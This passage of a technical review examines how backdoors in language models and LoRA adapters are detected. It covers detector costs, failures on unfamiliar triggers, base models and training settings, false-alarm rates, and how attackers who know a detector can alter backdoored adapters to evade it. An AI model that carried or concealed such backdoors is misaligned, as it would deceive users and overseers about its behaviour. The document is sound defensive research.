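| 1,000 | 49 | 3.2 | 57 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 0.3 | 57 |

The 13.7 hours exclude at least 256 further models that Xu and colleagues trained for validation, which would add at least 51 minutes. Shadow models can be trained in parallel, so a defender with 64 graphics cards could finish the setup in about a quarter of an hour, though the total cost would be the same.

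The figure of twelve seconds per example is also for very small networks. Xu and colleagues trained only 64 shadow models per architecture for larger image classifiers that tell dogs from cats, and gave time as the reason.

Protecting MNTD against evasion can take longer than the original inspection. In the version with random meta-classifier weights, the defender must retune the queries whenever they draw new weights. If tuning takes 125 seconds and the defender repeats it for every suspect model, each inspection takes more than twice as long as with Neural Cleanse, and MNTD never becomes faster overall. Xu and colleagues suggest keeping the same secret weights for a whole batch of suspect models, which would add 1.25 seconds per model in a batch of 100.

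Qiu and colleagues looked for a reliable threshold in MNTD, and computing time was not the main obstacle. The shadow models were trained with 100 passes over 2% of the original training data and the attacker's models with four passes over 50%, so both had about the same amount of training, equivalent to two passes over the full dataset. To imitate the attacker's models more closely, the defender would need 25 times as much data and would have to know how the attacker had trained them.

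### When inspection is expensive

MNTD sends ten queries to each suspect model. TABDet, the detector for several language tasks, sends about a million, and it must also send them to each of the 210 models in its training set. At an assumed speed of 1,000 inputs per second, this takes 17 minutes per suspect and 58 hours for the training set. The defender would need those 58 hours even if someone else supplied the trained models, as the TrojAI competition did.

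For a probe that checks inputs at run time, $M$ is the number of requests instead of models, and each check takes very little computation. If the activation vector has 4,096 numbers, scoring a prompt takes 4,096 multiplications, while a model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 14 billion operations per token.

Reviewing a probe's false alarms can cost far more than running the probe. If a service receives a million harmless requests a day and the probe wrongly flags 1% of them, spending one minute on each false alarm would take about 167 hours of work every day. The service could refuse flagged requests automatically instead, but users would then have 10,000 harmless requests refused each day.

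### PEFTGuard's training set and storage

MNTD used an unusually large number of examples, 4,096. BPROM, the detector for image models that uses borders of adjustable noise, needed about 20, and most adapter experiments have used a few hundred.

Sun and colleagues tested how many training adapters PEFTGuard needs by varying the number while keeping the test set fixed. They used Llama-2-7B adapters with the "Manchester United" backdoor. With 100 training adapters, half of them backdoored, detection accuracy was 97% and the AUC was 0.995. With 200 or more, accuracy was 100%. They used another 40 adapters for validation, so a defender needs 140 labelled adapters in total for 97% accuracy, or 240 for 100%.

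The difference between 97% and 100% is about three adapters in a test set of 100, so the exact number of training adapters at which accuracy levels off is uncertain. The test adapters also had the same kind of backdoor as the training adapters. If each kind of backdoor needed its own 200 training adapters, covering three kinds would take 600.

An adapter is much smaller than a model, but the cost of training it does not fall in proportion. Sun and colleagues point out that LoRA reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning but not the computation. Every training text still has to pass through the whole base model.

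Adapters save a lot of storage if the defender keeps them in their original form. PEFTGuard's input for one Llama-2-7B adapter contains 1.07 billion numbers, which take up 2.1 GB at 16 bits each, and 240 such inputs take up 515 GB. Sun and colleagues trained the classifier on four adapters at a time, so the inputs alone would occupy 8.6 GB per batch at this precision.

The defender can save disk space by storing only the thin matrices $B$ and $A$ and multiplying them to get the expanded inputs as needed. At rank 256, which Sun and colleagues used in several experiments, the thin matrices take up 268 MB per adapter, an eighth of the expanded size. At rank 16, they take up 17 MB. Multiplying them at rank 256 takes about 550 billion operations, which a modern graphics card can do in well under a second.

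Full-sized shadow models take up a lot of storage. MNTD runs its shadow models repeatedly while it tunes the queries, so the defender must keep them all until tuning ends. At 16 bits per weight, 4,096 complete copies of a 7-billion-parameter model would fill about 57 TB.

A simpler classifier needs less storage and less time to fit, but it doesn't reduce the work of making training examples. The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reduces each adapter to 20 numbers. Its 500 training adapters become a table of 10,000 numbers that fits in 20 kilobytes, but making that table still required fine-tuning all 500 adapters.

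Sun and colleagues released PADBench's 13,300 adapters, so anyone who wants to detect the same backdoors on the same base models only has to fit a classifier. They recognise that an attacker can also download the adapters and train a copy of the detector to practise evading it.

### A break-even example for adapters

Suppose that a repository wants to check adapters for one base model and is choosing between a PEFTGuard-style classifier and a trigger search. All the costs below are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow:

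| Step | Assumed cost in GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one labelled adapter | 1 |
| Fitting the classifier | 10 |
| Inspecting one suspect with the classifier | 0.01 |
| Searching one suspect for a trigger | 2 |

With 240 labelled adapters, the setup costs 250 GPU-hours. The break-even point is

$$M^* = \frac{240 \times 1 + 10}{2 - 0.01} \approx 125.6,$$

so the classifier is cheaper from the 126th suspect. If the repository has only 100 suspects, the classifier costs 2.51 GPU-hours per suspect and searching costs 2. With 1,000 suspects, the classifier's average falls to 0.26.

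The result depends heavily on how long a search takes. The repository would need 1,596 suspects to justify a classifier if a search took ten minutes, but only 11 if it took 24 hours. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that BAIT, which searches for the attacker's target output, failed to finish within 24 hours on the 270-million-parameter gemma-3-270m.

The repository might want to search each flagged adapter for a trigger it can test. If the classifier flags 5% of the suspects, these searches add an average of 0.1 GPU-hours per suspect and raise the break-even point only from 126 to 133. A quick classifier followed by a slow search can therefore take far fewer GPU-hours than searching every adapter. However, backdoored adapters that the classifier misses are never searched.

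### One classifier for each base model

The example assumed that every suspect adapts the same base model. Sun and colleagues state that any change in the input's dimensions requires a new classifier. Llama-2-13B has more layers and longer activation vectors than Llama-2-7B, so its adapters give PEFTGuard 80 matrices of 5,120 by 5,120, rather than 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. The original classifier also can't take a Llama-2-7B adapter that changes all four attention matrices in each layer, because that adapter gives 128 matrices instead of 64.

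Now suppose the repository has 1,000 suspects split equally among several base models, and each base model needs its own 240 labelled adapters and its own classifier. The other assumptions stay the same, so searching still takes 2 GPU-hours per suspect.

| Base models | Suspects per base model | Total setup cost | Average cost per suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 250 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,250 | 1.26 |
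| 8 | 125 | 2,000 | 2.01 |
| 20 | 50 | 5,000 | 5.01 |

With eight base models, the classifiers already cost slightly more than searching. The total number of suspects is therefore a poor guide to whether trained detectors are worthwhile, because each classifier has to inspect at least 126 suspects of its own to be worth training.

Real repositories are unlikely to be so evenly divided. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 adapters belong to one popular base model, 150 belong to another, and the remaining 150 are spread over 15 rarely used ones. Searching every adapter would take 2,000 GPU-hours, and training classifiers for all 17 base models would take 4,260. Training classifiers for the two popular models and searching the other 150 adapters would take about 809. On these figures, it makes sense to train detectors for the most popular base models and use search for the rest.

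Defenders may be able to avoid some of the repeated work. Sun and colleagues report strong results from a single classifier trained on adapters from different base models, which they shrank to a common size. They did not publish the figures, and they say that performance on base models outside the training set needs further investigation. A common size would let a defender combine existing examples, but the defender would still need new ones for an unfamiliar base model unless the classifier also worked on it. They acknowledge that a completely new detection scenario currently requires "substantial time for training and deployment".

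### Do detectors "require training a new model altogether"?

Bullwinkel and colleagues complain that existing detection methods often need labelled backdoor examples or knowledge of the attacker's task, or "require training a new model altogether". For the last point they cite only a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues, which does not support a complaint about detectors. Its title describes an algorithm for removing backdoors, and Bullwinkel and colleagues later list it under removal by distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one.

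The complaint can still reasonably be applied to meta-classifiers such as MNTD, which uses hundreds or thousands of shadow models. Bullwinkel and colleagues want a method that needs no additional training and no "surrogate models", which rules out shadow models. But a removal method that retrains the suspect has to repeat the work for every suspect, whereas MNTD can reuse its shadow models for every suspect with the same task, so it is fairer to call MNTD expensive to set up than expensive to use.

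The complaint is strongest when the suspect model is a complete language model of unknown origin. Shadow models should resemble the suspect model, and the cheapest way to achieve this is to fine-tune copies of it. But if it has a backdoor, the copies will probably have it too, so the defender can't be sure that the "clean" examples are clean. Starting from a trusted model with the same architecture avoids this problem, but there may not be one. The remaining option is to pretrain new models from scratch, but pretraining hundreds of large language models is far too expensive.

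Adapter classifiers avoid this difficulty if the defender trusts the base model. The defender still has to train many adapters and a classifier, but the base model stays frozen and nobody has to build a new language model. Whether a few hundred fine-tuning runs are too many depends on how many suspect adapters the defender needs to check.

A simple probe has to be retrained for every new model, but this takes very little compute. Anthropic's smallest training set consisted of two short texts, and calculating the probe's direction took one run of the model on each. Checking that the probe works takes more effort, because the defender needs a backdoor with a known trigger and may have to fine-tune a copy of the model to get one. Probes that use sparse features also need an autoencoder for each base model, which somebody has to train if no public one exists.

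Methods without a trained detector also take a lot of work to evaluate. To test their scanner, Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned 45 backdoored models and added two existing backdoored models and 13 clean ones. A user of the scanner doesn't have to repeat that work for each new base model if the scanner's settings carry over. They may not always, since Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted the parts of their search score differently for the two kinds of backdoor they tested.

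### Shadow models at frontier scale

Published work on meta-classifiers has used shadow models that are probably far smaller than the most capable current systems. The largest base model in PADBench has 13 billion parameters. In a similar approach, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* planted a backdoor in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B to train its feature classifiers. Larger shadow models may exist, particularly inside companies that don't publish such work, but neither study is evidence about detection at that scale.

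The formula gives a rough estimate of the cost if we again assume that fine-tuning an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model takes one GPU-hour, and that GPU time rises in proportion to the number of parameters. For a trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token, one adapter would take about 143 GPU-hours and 240 adapters about 34,000. A large AI company could afford that, but few academic groups could.

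Searching a larger model also costs more. If search and classifier costs grew as fast as adapter costs, the break-even point would stay at 126 suspects. A company that hosts thousands of customers' adapters for one large model could easily exceed that number. To check a single new model before release, a company would pay about 125 times as much for the classifier as for one search.

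## Does a detector recognise attacks and models it was not trained on?

A trained detector is worth building only if it works on models that other people made. During training it learns the differences between the clean and backdoored examples its maker produced. An outside model may have a different trigger, base model or training history, and those differences may then be weaker, absent or reversed. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift.

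In symbols, let $P$ be the process that produced the defender's examples and $Q$ the process that produces the models the defender will inspect. Training looks for a classifier $g$ with a low average error on models from $P$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(f,b)\sim P}\big[L(g(\mathcal{F}(f)),\,b)\big],$$

but the defender needs the same average to be low for $Q$. A held-out test set from $P$ gives no guarantee of that, however large it is.

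Most of the near-perfect scores reported for adapter detectors come from held-out tests of this kind. For example, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested their 20-number detector on adapters with the same two triggers and the same range of poisoning rates as the training adapters. The clean test adapters came from four of the eight datasets used in training, and were new to the classifier only because they were trained on different samples of that data.

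### Unfamiliar triggers

Sun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard on triggers it had not seen in training. They used Llama-2-7B adapters that sort news stories into four categories, with four kinds of trigger and one target, the category "World". They trained a separate classifier on each kind of trigger and tested it on all four. Each cell shows detection accuracy, with the AUC in brackets:

| Trained on | Tested on fixed sentence | Tested on rare letter strings | Tested on sentence structure | Tested on biblical style |
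|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98% (0.996) | 54% (0.851) | 54% (0.892) | 64% (0.965) |
| Rare letter strings | 50% (0.670) | 100% (1.000) | 50% (0.722) | 50% (0.662) |
| Sentence structure | 61% (0.845) | 57% (0.828) | 99% (0.998) | 95% (0.986) |
| Biblical style | 50% (0.718) | 50% (0.795) | 50% (0.849) | 100% (1.000) |

Accuracy was at least 98% on familiar triggers, but between 50% and 64% in 11 of the 12 tests on unfamiliar ones. Chance level on a balanced test is 50%.

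The exception is the classifier trained on sentence structures, which scored 95% on biblical style. Both triggers change the writing throughout a text instead of inserting something into it, which might explain the transfer. But a classifier trained on biblical style scored only 50% on sentence structures, so a detector trained on one attack won't necessarily recognise a similar one.

The errors were probably almost all missed backdoors. The benchmark uses the same 250 clean adapters for all four kinds of trigger. The classifiers trained on letter strings and on biblical style made no mistakes on familiar attacks, so they must have recognised the clean test adapters as clean. They scored exactly 50% on unfamiliar attacks, so they must have labelled practically every backdoored adapter clean too. A repository using one of these classifiers would see no false alarms and might conclude that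 its adapters were safe.

### How a good ranking can give chance accuracy

Several classifiers in the table ranked unfamiliar adapters much better than their accuracy suggests. The one trained on the fixed sentence had an AUC of 0.965 on biblical style but only 64% accuracy.

Suppose a classifier scores adapters from 0 to 1 and flags any that score above 0.5. Clean adapters score between 0.01 and 0.05, and backdoored ones with the familiar trigger score above 0.95. Adapters with an unfamiliar trigger show a weaker version of the same pattern and score between 0.10 and 0.30. They all score higher than every clean adapter, so the AUC is 1.0. But none reaches 0.5, so the classifier labels them all clean and its accuracy on a balanced test is 50%.

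A threshold of 0.07 would classify all of these adapters correctly, so the classifier has learned something that applies to the new attack, and only the threshold is wrong. With an AUC of 0.66, by contrast, a random clean adapter scores higher than a random backdoored one about a third of the time, and no threshold can correct that.

Qiu and colleagues found a similar problem in MNTD, but there the scores of both clean and backdoored models had risen, so the old threshold flagged nearly every model. A shift in scores can therefore cause either missed backdoors or false alarms, and the AUC does not distinguish between them.

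### Other fine-tuning methods and ranks

PEFTGuard transferred much better between most types of adapter. Sun and colleagues trained it on ordinary LoRA adapters of rank 256 with the "Manchester United" backdoor, then tested it on adapters with the same backdoor but a different fine-tuning method or rank:

| Adapters tested | Detection accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 256 (as in training) | 100% | 1.000 |
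| QLoRA | 100% | 1.000 |
| LoRA+ | 99.0% | 1.000 |
| DoRA | 99.3% | 1.000 |
| AdaLoRA | 50.0% | 0.000 |
| LoRA, ranks 8 to 128 | 98.7–100% | 0.998–1.000 |
| LoRA, ranks 512 and 1,024 | 98.7–99.0% | 0.995–0.999 |
| LoRA, rank 2,048 | 96.0% | 0.995 |

QLoRA compresses the base model during fine-tuning, LoRA+ trains LoRA's two thin matrices at different learning rates, and DoRA treats the size and direction of the weights separately. None of these changes affected the classifier much.

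PEFTGuard's results across ranks contrast with those in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, where a threshold set at rank 16 failed at ranks 8 and 32 because the rank changed the size-based statistic. PEFTGuard may have learned a pattern that depends less on size. Its task may also have been easier, because its backdoored adapters had learned to write toxic text, while the training data for those in the other study differed from the clean adapters' data by only a few examples.

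The detector clearly fails only on AdaLoRA, where its AUC is 0. Every backdoored model scored lower than every clean one, so a defender who knew about the reversal could flag low scores instead of high ones.

The accuracy of 50% shows what the classifier did with these scores. Let $c$ be the share of clean adapters it flags and $d$ the share of backdoored ones. On a balanced test,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{d + (1-c)}{2}.$$

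When all the clean adapters score higher than all the backdoored ones, the classifier cannot flag a backdoored adapter without also flagging every clean one. So either $d = 0$ or $c = 1$, and the accuracy is at most 50%. It reaches 50% only if the classifier gives every adapter the same label. PEFTGuard must therefore have labelled all the AdaLoRA adapters clean or all of them backdoored, and the published figures do not show which.

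Sun and colleagues suggest that the failure may come from AdaLoRA adjusting the rank during training. Low rank alone is not a good explanation, because PEFTGuard correctly classified about 99% of both the LoRA+ adapters and one group of ordinary LoRA adapters, which had the same rank of 8 as the AdaLoRA adapters. The AdaLoRA backdoors were also unusually weak, which may have contributed. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the classifier on AdaLoRA adapters with strong backdoors and on LoRA adapters with backdoors as weak as the original AdaLoRA ones.

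### Unfamiliar base models

A PEFTGuard classifier can't take adapters from a base model with different dimensions, so its maker has to train a new one. Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat both have 32 layers and attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, so a classifier trained on adapters for one could at least be tested on adapters for the other. PADBench contains adapters for both, but Sun and colleagues don't report this test.

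There is some evidence that a detector would have difficulty with base models it was not trained on. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues averaged their five statistics over all the matrices in each of 2,104 adapters and compared the results by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite patterns to 1 for matching ones. The average similarity was 0.322 between adapters for the same base model and −0.154 between adapters for different base models. The base model affected the statistics more than the presence of a backdoor did.

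The comparison also found a small common signal. Across base models, two clean adapters or two backdoored ones were more alike than a clean one and a backdoored one. A classifier might be able to use that signal if it could first correct for the base model. But a high value of a statistic can suggest a backdoor in one base model, while a low value of the same statistic suggests one in another. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues allowed for this by scoring each statistic in whichever direction worked better. For a new base model, the better direction is unknown, and the wrong choice would produce a reversed ranking like the one for AdaLoRA.

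The same poisoned data can create different backdoors in different base models. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the training trigger began with the word "per". Adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to respond to references to an RFC, while adapters for Llama-3.2-1B responded mainly to the word "per". In the two Llama adapters with strong backdoors, prefixes that began with "per" triggered the backdoor 84% and 90% of the time, compared with 6% and 10% for other prefixes.

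The study's behaviour test still caught these adapters with its old threshold, because several of the test's prefixes happened to begin with "per". Its success on a new base model therefore depended partly on the choice of prefixes. When the study used an unrelated trigger, the backdoor did not respond to any of the other kinds of prefix in the test, so the statistic designed to detect one unusually effective prefix failed entirely.

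Detection techniques transfer even less well between different kinds of AI system. Reese and colleagues report that techniques developed for image recognition often failed on language, and that the TrojAI teams had to do substantial work to adapt them. For language models, TABDet handles several tasks with one classifier, but only tasks that were in its training set.

### Different training settings

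A detector can also fail when the task, base model and type of trigger stay the same, as Yan and colleagues showed with the random forest that uses five summary statistics from each layer of a model.

In the ninth TrojAI round, the forest labelled all the clean models correctly but missed 31% of the backdoored ones. The conditions were favourable because the forest was trained on models whose settings came from the ranges TrojAI used to build its benchmark.

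Yan and colleagues then built backdoored versions of RoBERTa-base for two tasks, judging film reviews and recognising hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They kept the triggers fixed and varied how intensively each model trained on the poisoned data. In one hate-speech experiment, the forest's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

These percentages count only backdoored models, so 0% means the forest labelled all of them clean. The backdoors still worked. When the researchers plotted the statistics the forest uses, the models it missed were far from the backdoored models in its training set.

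A random forest cannot detect that a model is unfamiliar. In the hate-speech experiments, each of its 200 trees applied at most three yes-or-no tests to a model's statistics. A model with values far outside the training range is still sorted into one of each tree's existing groups. The forest therefore still classifies the model, and in these experiments the result was always "clean".

The study also tested two methods that search for triggers, PICCOLO and DBS, giving 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. Changing the training intensity made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of them. PICCOLO had detected 81% of the backdoored models in the TrojAI round, but it detected almost none of the backdoored film-review models in this study, even though the task was similar and the training settings were ordinary.

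Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only one small base model, two-class tasks and backdoors planted with poisoned data. It does not show whether PEFTGuard has the same weakness, and PADBench has no comparable experiment.

### More varied training and classifier fusion

The most direct remedy is to train the detector on a wider range of examples. Yan and colleagues suggest including backdoored models trained at different intensities, though they did not test this. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on three kinds of trigger together and tested it on the fourth. They also changed the classifier's training in two ways.

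The first change was contrastive learning, which trains the classifier to represent examples with the same label similarly. Write $z_i$ for the list of numbers by which the classifier represents adapter $i$, scaled to length 1, and $S(i)$ for the other adapters in the batch with the same label. The standard supervised form of the loss is

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|S(i)|}\sum_{p\in S(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\kappa)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\kappa)},$$

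where $\kappa$ is a constant that controls how strongly the loss focuses on the most similar adapters. The loss falls as $z_i$ becomes more similar to the representations of adapters with the same label and less similar to the rest. If the labels are just "clean" and "backdoored", the classifier has to represent all three attacks in a similar way, which encourages it to use features they share.

The second change was model fusion. The researchers trained three classifiers on the same data, each on all three attacks, and averaged their weights to make a single classifier. The results were:

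| Kind of trigger left out of training | Accuracy on the three familiar kinds | Accuracy on the unfamiliar kind | AUC on the unfamiliar kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biblical style | 95% | 95% | 0.989 |
| Sentence structure | 100% | 91% | 0.993 |
| Rare letter strings | 94% | 90% | 0.946 |
| Fixed sentence | 93% | 93% | 0.922 |

This is a large improvement on the 50% to 64% that was typical after training on one attack. But three of the four combined classifiers did worse on familiar attacks, scoring 93% to 95%, whereas the specialised ones had scored at least 98%.

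"Unfamiliar" here means only that the trigger was new. The base model, news task, fine-tuning method and target category were the same as in training. The results do not show whether a classifier trained this way would recognise a backdoor with a different purpose, such as inserting vulnerabilities into code.

Sun and colleagues also removed parts of the method, using sentence structures as the unfamiliar attack:

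| Kinds of trigger in training | Contrastive learning | Classifiers averaged | Detection accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two (best of three pairs) | Yes | 3 | 59% | 0.973 |
| Three | Yes | No averaging | 68% | 0.972 |
| Three | No | 3 | 74% | 0.936 |
| Three | Yes | 2 | 85% | 0.988 |
| Three | Yes | 3 | 91% | 0.993 |

With contrastive learning and three attacks, averaging three classifiers raised accuracy from 68% to 91%, while the AUC rose only from 0.972 to 0.993. The ranking was already good, so averaging seems to have helped mostly by moving scores to the correct side of the threshold. A better threshold might have achieved much of the same gain without averaging, but the paper does not report that comparison. It also does not test three attacks without both contrastive learning and averaging, so the benefit of attack variety alone is unknown.

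The 91% is based on 100 test adapters, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 95%. The figure would also be somewhat optimistic if the researchers decided how many classifiers to average after seeing these results.

Of these remedies, variety adds the most work, because someone has to make backdoored adapters for each new attack. Matching the scale of the single-attack experiments would take about 200 more per attack, though the clean adapters can be reused. Fusion needs no new adapters. It triples the time spent fitting the classifier, but an inspection takes no more compute than before because the result is one classifier of the original size.

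### Recalibrating the threshold

Recalibration keeps the classifier and changes only its threshold. The defender scores some new adapters with known labels, made the same way as the suspect ones, and sets the threshold from their scores. Clean adapters are enough to control false alarms, and the defender can make them without knowing anything about the attack.

If the defender sets the threshold at the highest score among $n$ clean adapters, another clean adapter from the same process has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of exceeding it. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 99 clean adapters. This is still less work than building a new training set, but the defender may have to repeat it for every new base model, rank or fine-tuning method.

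Recalibrating the threshold helps only if the detector still ranks backdoored models above clean ones. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the weight statistic still had an AUC of 1.000 at LoRA ranks 8 and 32, so a separate threshold for each rank would have corrected the errors. On Qwen2.5-7B, its AUC was about 0.65, so no threshold would have worked well. A backdoor raised the statistic by about 4.2 standard deviations, measured among clean adapters, in the 1.5B model, but by only 0.26 in the 7B model. The best of the 19 statistics caught only 9 of the 19 backdoored 7B adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones.

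More clean adapters would have given a better estimate of the normal variation but would not have solved this problem, because that variation was already larger than the effect of the backdoor. The study proposes comparing each adapter with a set of clean ones for the same base model, or combining several statistics, but it tests neither.

A defender who tests only clean adapters also cannot tell whether a classifier ranks backdoored adapters below clean ones. If the defender had recalibrated PEFTGuard for AdaLoRA by setting the threshold at the highest clean score, the false-positive rate would have been zero, but the classifier would have missed every backdoored adapter because they all scored below the threshold. To notice the failure, the defender would have to plant backdoors in a few AdaLoRA adapters and check their scores.

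## How far can a verdict be trusted?

Even if a detector works as well on strangers' adapters as it did in testing, most of its alarms can be false, because backdoored adapters are probably rare in practice but common in the tests behind the published scores.

### When most adapters are clean

Suppose that a repository holds 10,000 adapters and 1% of them have backdoors. A detector catches 95% of the backdoored adapters and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones:

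| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms (16%) are correct, because clean adapters outnumber backdoored ones 99 to 1 and the detector has the same error rate on both.

In general, let $\rho$ be the share of adapters with backdoors, $d$ the share of those that the detector catches and $c$ its false-positive rate. Bayes' theorem gives

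$$\Pr(\text{backdoored} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\rho d}{\rho d + (1-\rho)\,c}.$$

An alarm is still strong evidence. Before the check, the odds that an adapter has a backdoor are 1 to 99. An alarm multiplies them by $d/c$, which is 19 here. This gives odds of 19 to 99, which is the same 16% probability.

The same detector looks very different on a benchmark. In most PADBench experiments, in the MNTD tests and in the ninth TrojAI round, half the models had backdoors. With 10,000 adapters and different shares of backdoors, the detector would give these results:

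| Share with backdoors | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | About 500 | 2% |

Researchers have a good reason to balance their tests. If only 1% of 500 adapters had backdoors, there would be five to detect, too few to measure a detection rate. A balanced test measures $d$ and $c$ well, but a reader has to combine them with a realistic $\rho$ to know what an alarm means. Detection accuracy can't replace this calculation, because a program that labels everything clean scores 50% on the benchmark and 99% on the repository, even though it misses every backdoor.

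The 1% figure is an assumption. Xu and colleagues expect most models from producers to be benign, but give no number. If 1% is about right and the detector still catches 95% of backdoors, its false-positive rate must be below 0.96% for most of its alarms to be right. For nine in ten to be right, the rate must be below 0.11%.

### What a test without false alarms proves

Small tests can't show that a false-positive rate is that low. If the true rate is $c$, the chance of seeing no false alarms on $n$ independent clean models is $(1-c)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $c$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

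$$(1-c)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Yan and colleagues ran their random forest on 70 clean models from the ninth TrojAI round, and it flagged none. The 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is therefore $1 - 0.05^{1/70}$, or about 4.2%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 70 models would be less than one in 20. One false alarm would have raised the bound to 6.6%.

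The forest caught 69% of the backdoored models in that round. With a false-alarm rate between 0% and 4.2%, it would catch about 69 of the 100 backdoored models in a pool of 10,000 and raise between 0 and 415 false alarms. The test result is therefore compatible with anywhere from 14% to 100% of its alarms being correct.

| Clean models tested without a false alarm | 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate |
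|---|---|
| 17 | 16.2% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A typical PEFTGuard test has about 50 clean adapters, so even if the detector flags none of them, its false-positive rate could be as high as 5.8%. Averaging over three training runs, as Sun and colleagues did, doesn't lower this bound because it adds no clean adapters to the test. By the same formula, a detector that catches all 50 backdoored adapters in a test could still miss up to 5.8% of similar ones.

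Lowering the bound to 0.11% would require about 2,800 clean adapters. If each took one GPU-hour to fine-tune, testing the detector would take 11 times the 250 GPU-hours assumed earlier for building it.

A repository can find an upper bound on the false-positive rate with less work by running the detector on the adapters it already holds. If $\rho$ is the share of adapters with backdoors, $d$ the detection rate and $c$ the false-positive rate, the share flagged is $\rho d + (1-\rho)c$, which is at least $(1-\rho)c$. If the detector flags 10 adapters out of 10,000 and at most 1% of them have backdoors, its false-positive rate on that collection is at most about 0.1%. The repository doesn't need to know which adapters are clean. This check doesn't measure the detection rate, so a detector that never flags anything would pass it.

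All these bounds also assume that the test models resemble the ones the defender will inspect.

### A scanner that clears nobody

A detector can avoid declaring a backdoored model clean by never declaring any model clean. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, describes a forensic scanner that behaved this way on 22 model files. It has three possible verdicts:

| | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
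|---|---|---|---|
| 5 files with backdoors | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean files | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The verdict comes from a hand-written rule, and Tanveer describes no trained classifier. If a trusted copy of the model is available, the scanner first compares the weights. It then tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual activations, and puts the most promising tokens into ordinary chat prompts. Finally, it searches the model's answers for requests to run a program, download something or open a file, without carrying them out. The scanner labels the file "backdoored" if it finds such a request in a chat context, "suspicious" if it finds weaker evidence, and "clean" only if it finds neither.

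The scanner found some weaker evidence of a backdoor in all 17 clean files, because models tend to react differently to rare and special tokens than to ordinary text, whether or not they have a backdoor. Tanveer acknowledges that this leaves people with many harmless models to review, and presents the scanner as an aid to investigation rather than a way to approve models.

In this test, all the clean files received the verdict "suspicious", but only one in five of the backdoored files did. The name is therefore misleading, because on these counts the verdict makes a backdoor less likely. It would lower the odds of a backdoor from 1:99 to about 1:500, though one file is far too little evidence for that calculation. A user who rejected models marked "suspicious" would reject every clean model in the test.

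The verdict "backdoored" was more informative, with no false alarms on 17 clean files. With so few files, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is still 16.2%. At that rate, a repository of 10,000 models, 100 of them backdoored, would get about 1,600 false alarms and 80 correct detections.

Even this bound is too generous, because Tanveer refined the rule on the same files, and some of the backdoored files were variants of one another. Earlier versions of the rule had raised false alarms over a harmless tutorial on base64, a way of encoding data as text, and over strings that clean GPT-2 and Llama models produced. The final rule avoids those mistakes, but only tests on new files could show whether it makes others.

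Weight comparison alone would not have been enough for a verdict, because it can also flag a harmless model. In a separate test, Tanveer compared three modified Llama-3.2-3B models with the original: one with a backdoor written directly into its weights, one trained on poisoned data to be a sleeper agent, and one fine-tuned for a harmless purpose. The comparison flagged all three. The most unusual row of weights was 14.6 standard deviations from the average in the sleeper agent and 14.1 in the harmless model.

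The scanner reports evidence that an investigator can check by repeating the inputs. For one modified Phi-4-mini model, it reported a token and the request to open Notepad that followed. For a modified Llama-3.1-8B, it found six tokens that each led to a request to open the calculator. But the scanner gives its strongest verdict only when the model requests an action, so a backdoor that only makes a model write insults would probably be rated no higher than "suspicious". An edited GPT-2 whose target was not an action received that verdict.

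### Attackers who know the detector

The error rates given so far are for attackers who make no effort to avoid detection. An attacker who knows every detail of MNTD can always produce a backdoored model that MNTD labels clean, with hardly any loss of accuracy or attack success. To counter this, Xu and colleagues use the randomised version of MNTD, whose secret weights the attacker cannot know. Against attackers who try to evade it, its AUC averaged about 0.89 over nine tests and ranged from 0.76 to 0.97.

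An attacker who trains a copy of PEFTGuard can alter backdoored adapters so that the original detector misses many or all of them. Sun and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that these changes also damage the adapter, which would be a considerable drawback for the attacker. In one test, 65% of the altered adapters escaped detection, while accuracy on clean film reviews stayed at 97% and the backdoor still worked on 79% of reviews containing the trigger.

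Evasion mainly makes the verdict "clean" less reliable. If attackers learned to evade the detector in the repository example completely, while its false-positive rate stayed at 5%, it would raise 495 alarms instead of 590. The 9,505 adapters it passed would include all 100 backdoored ones, so an adapter labelled clean would be no safer than one chosen at random.

### Two limits on any detector

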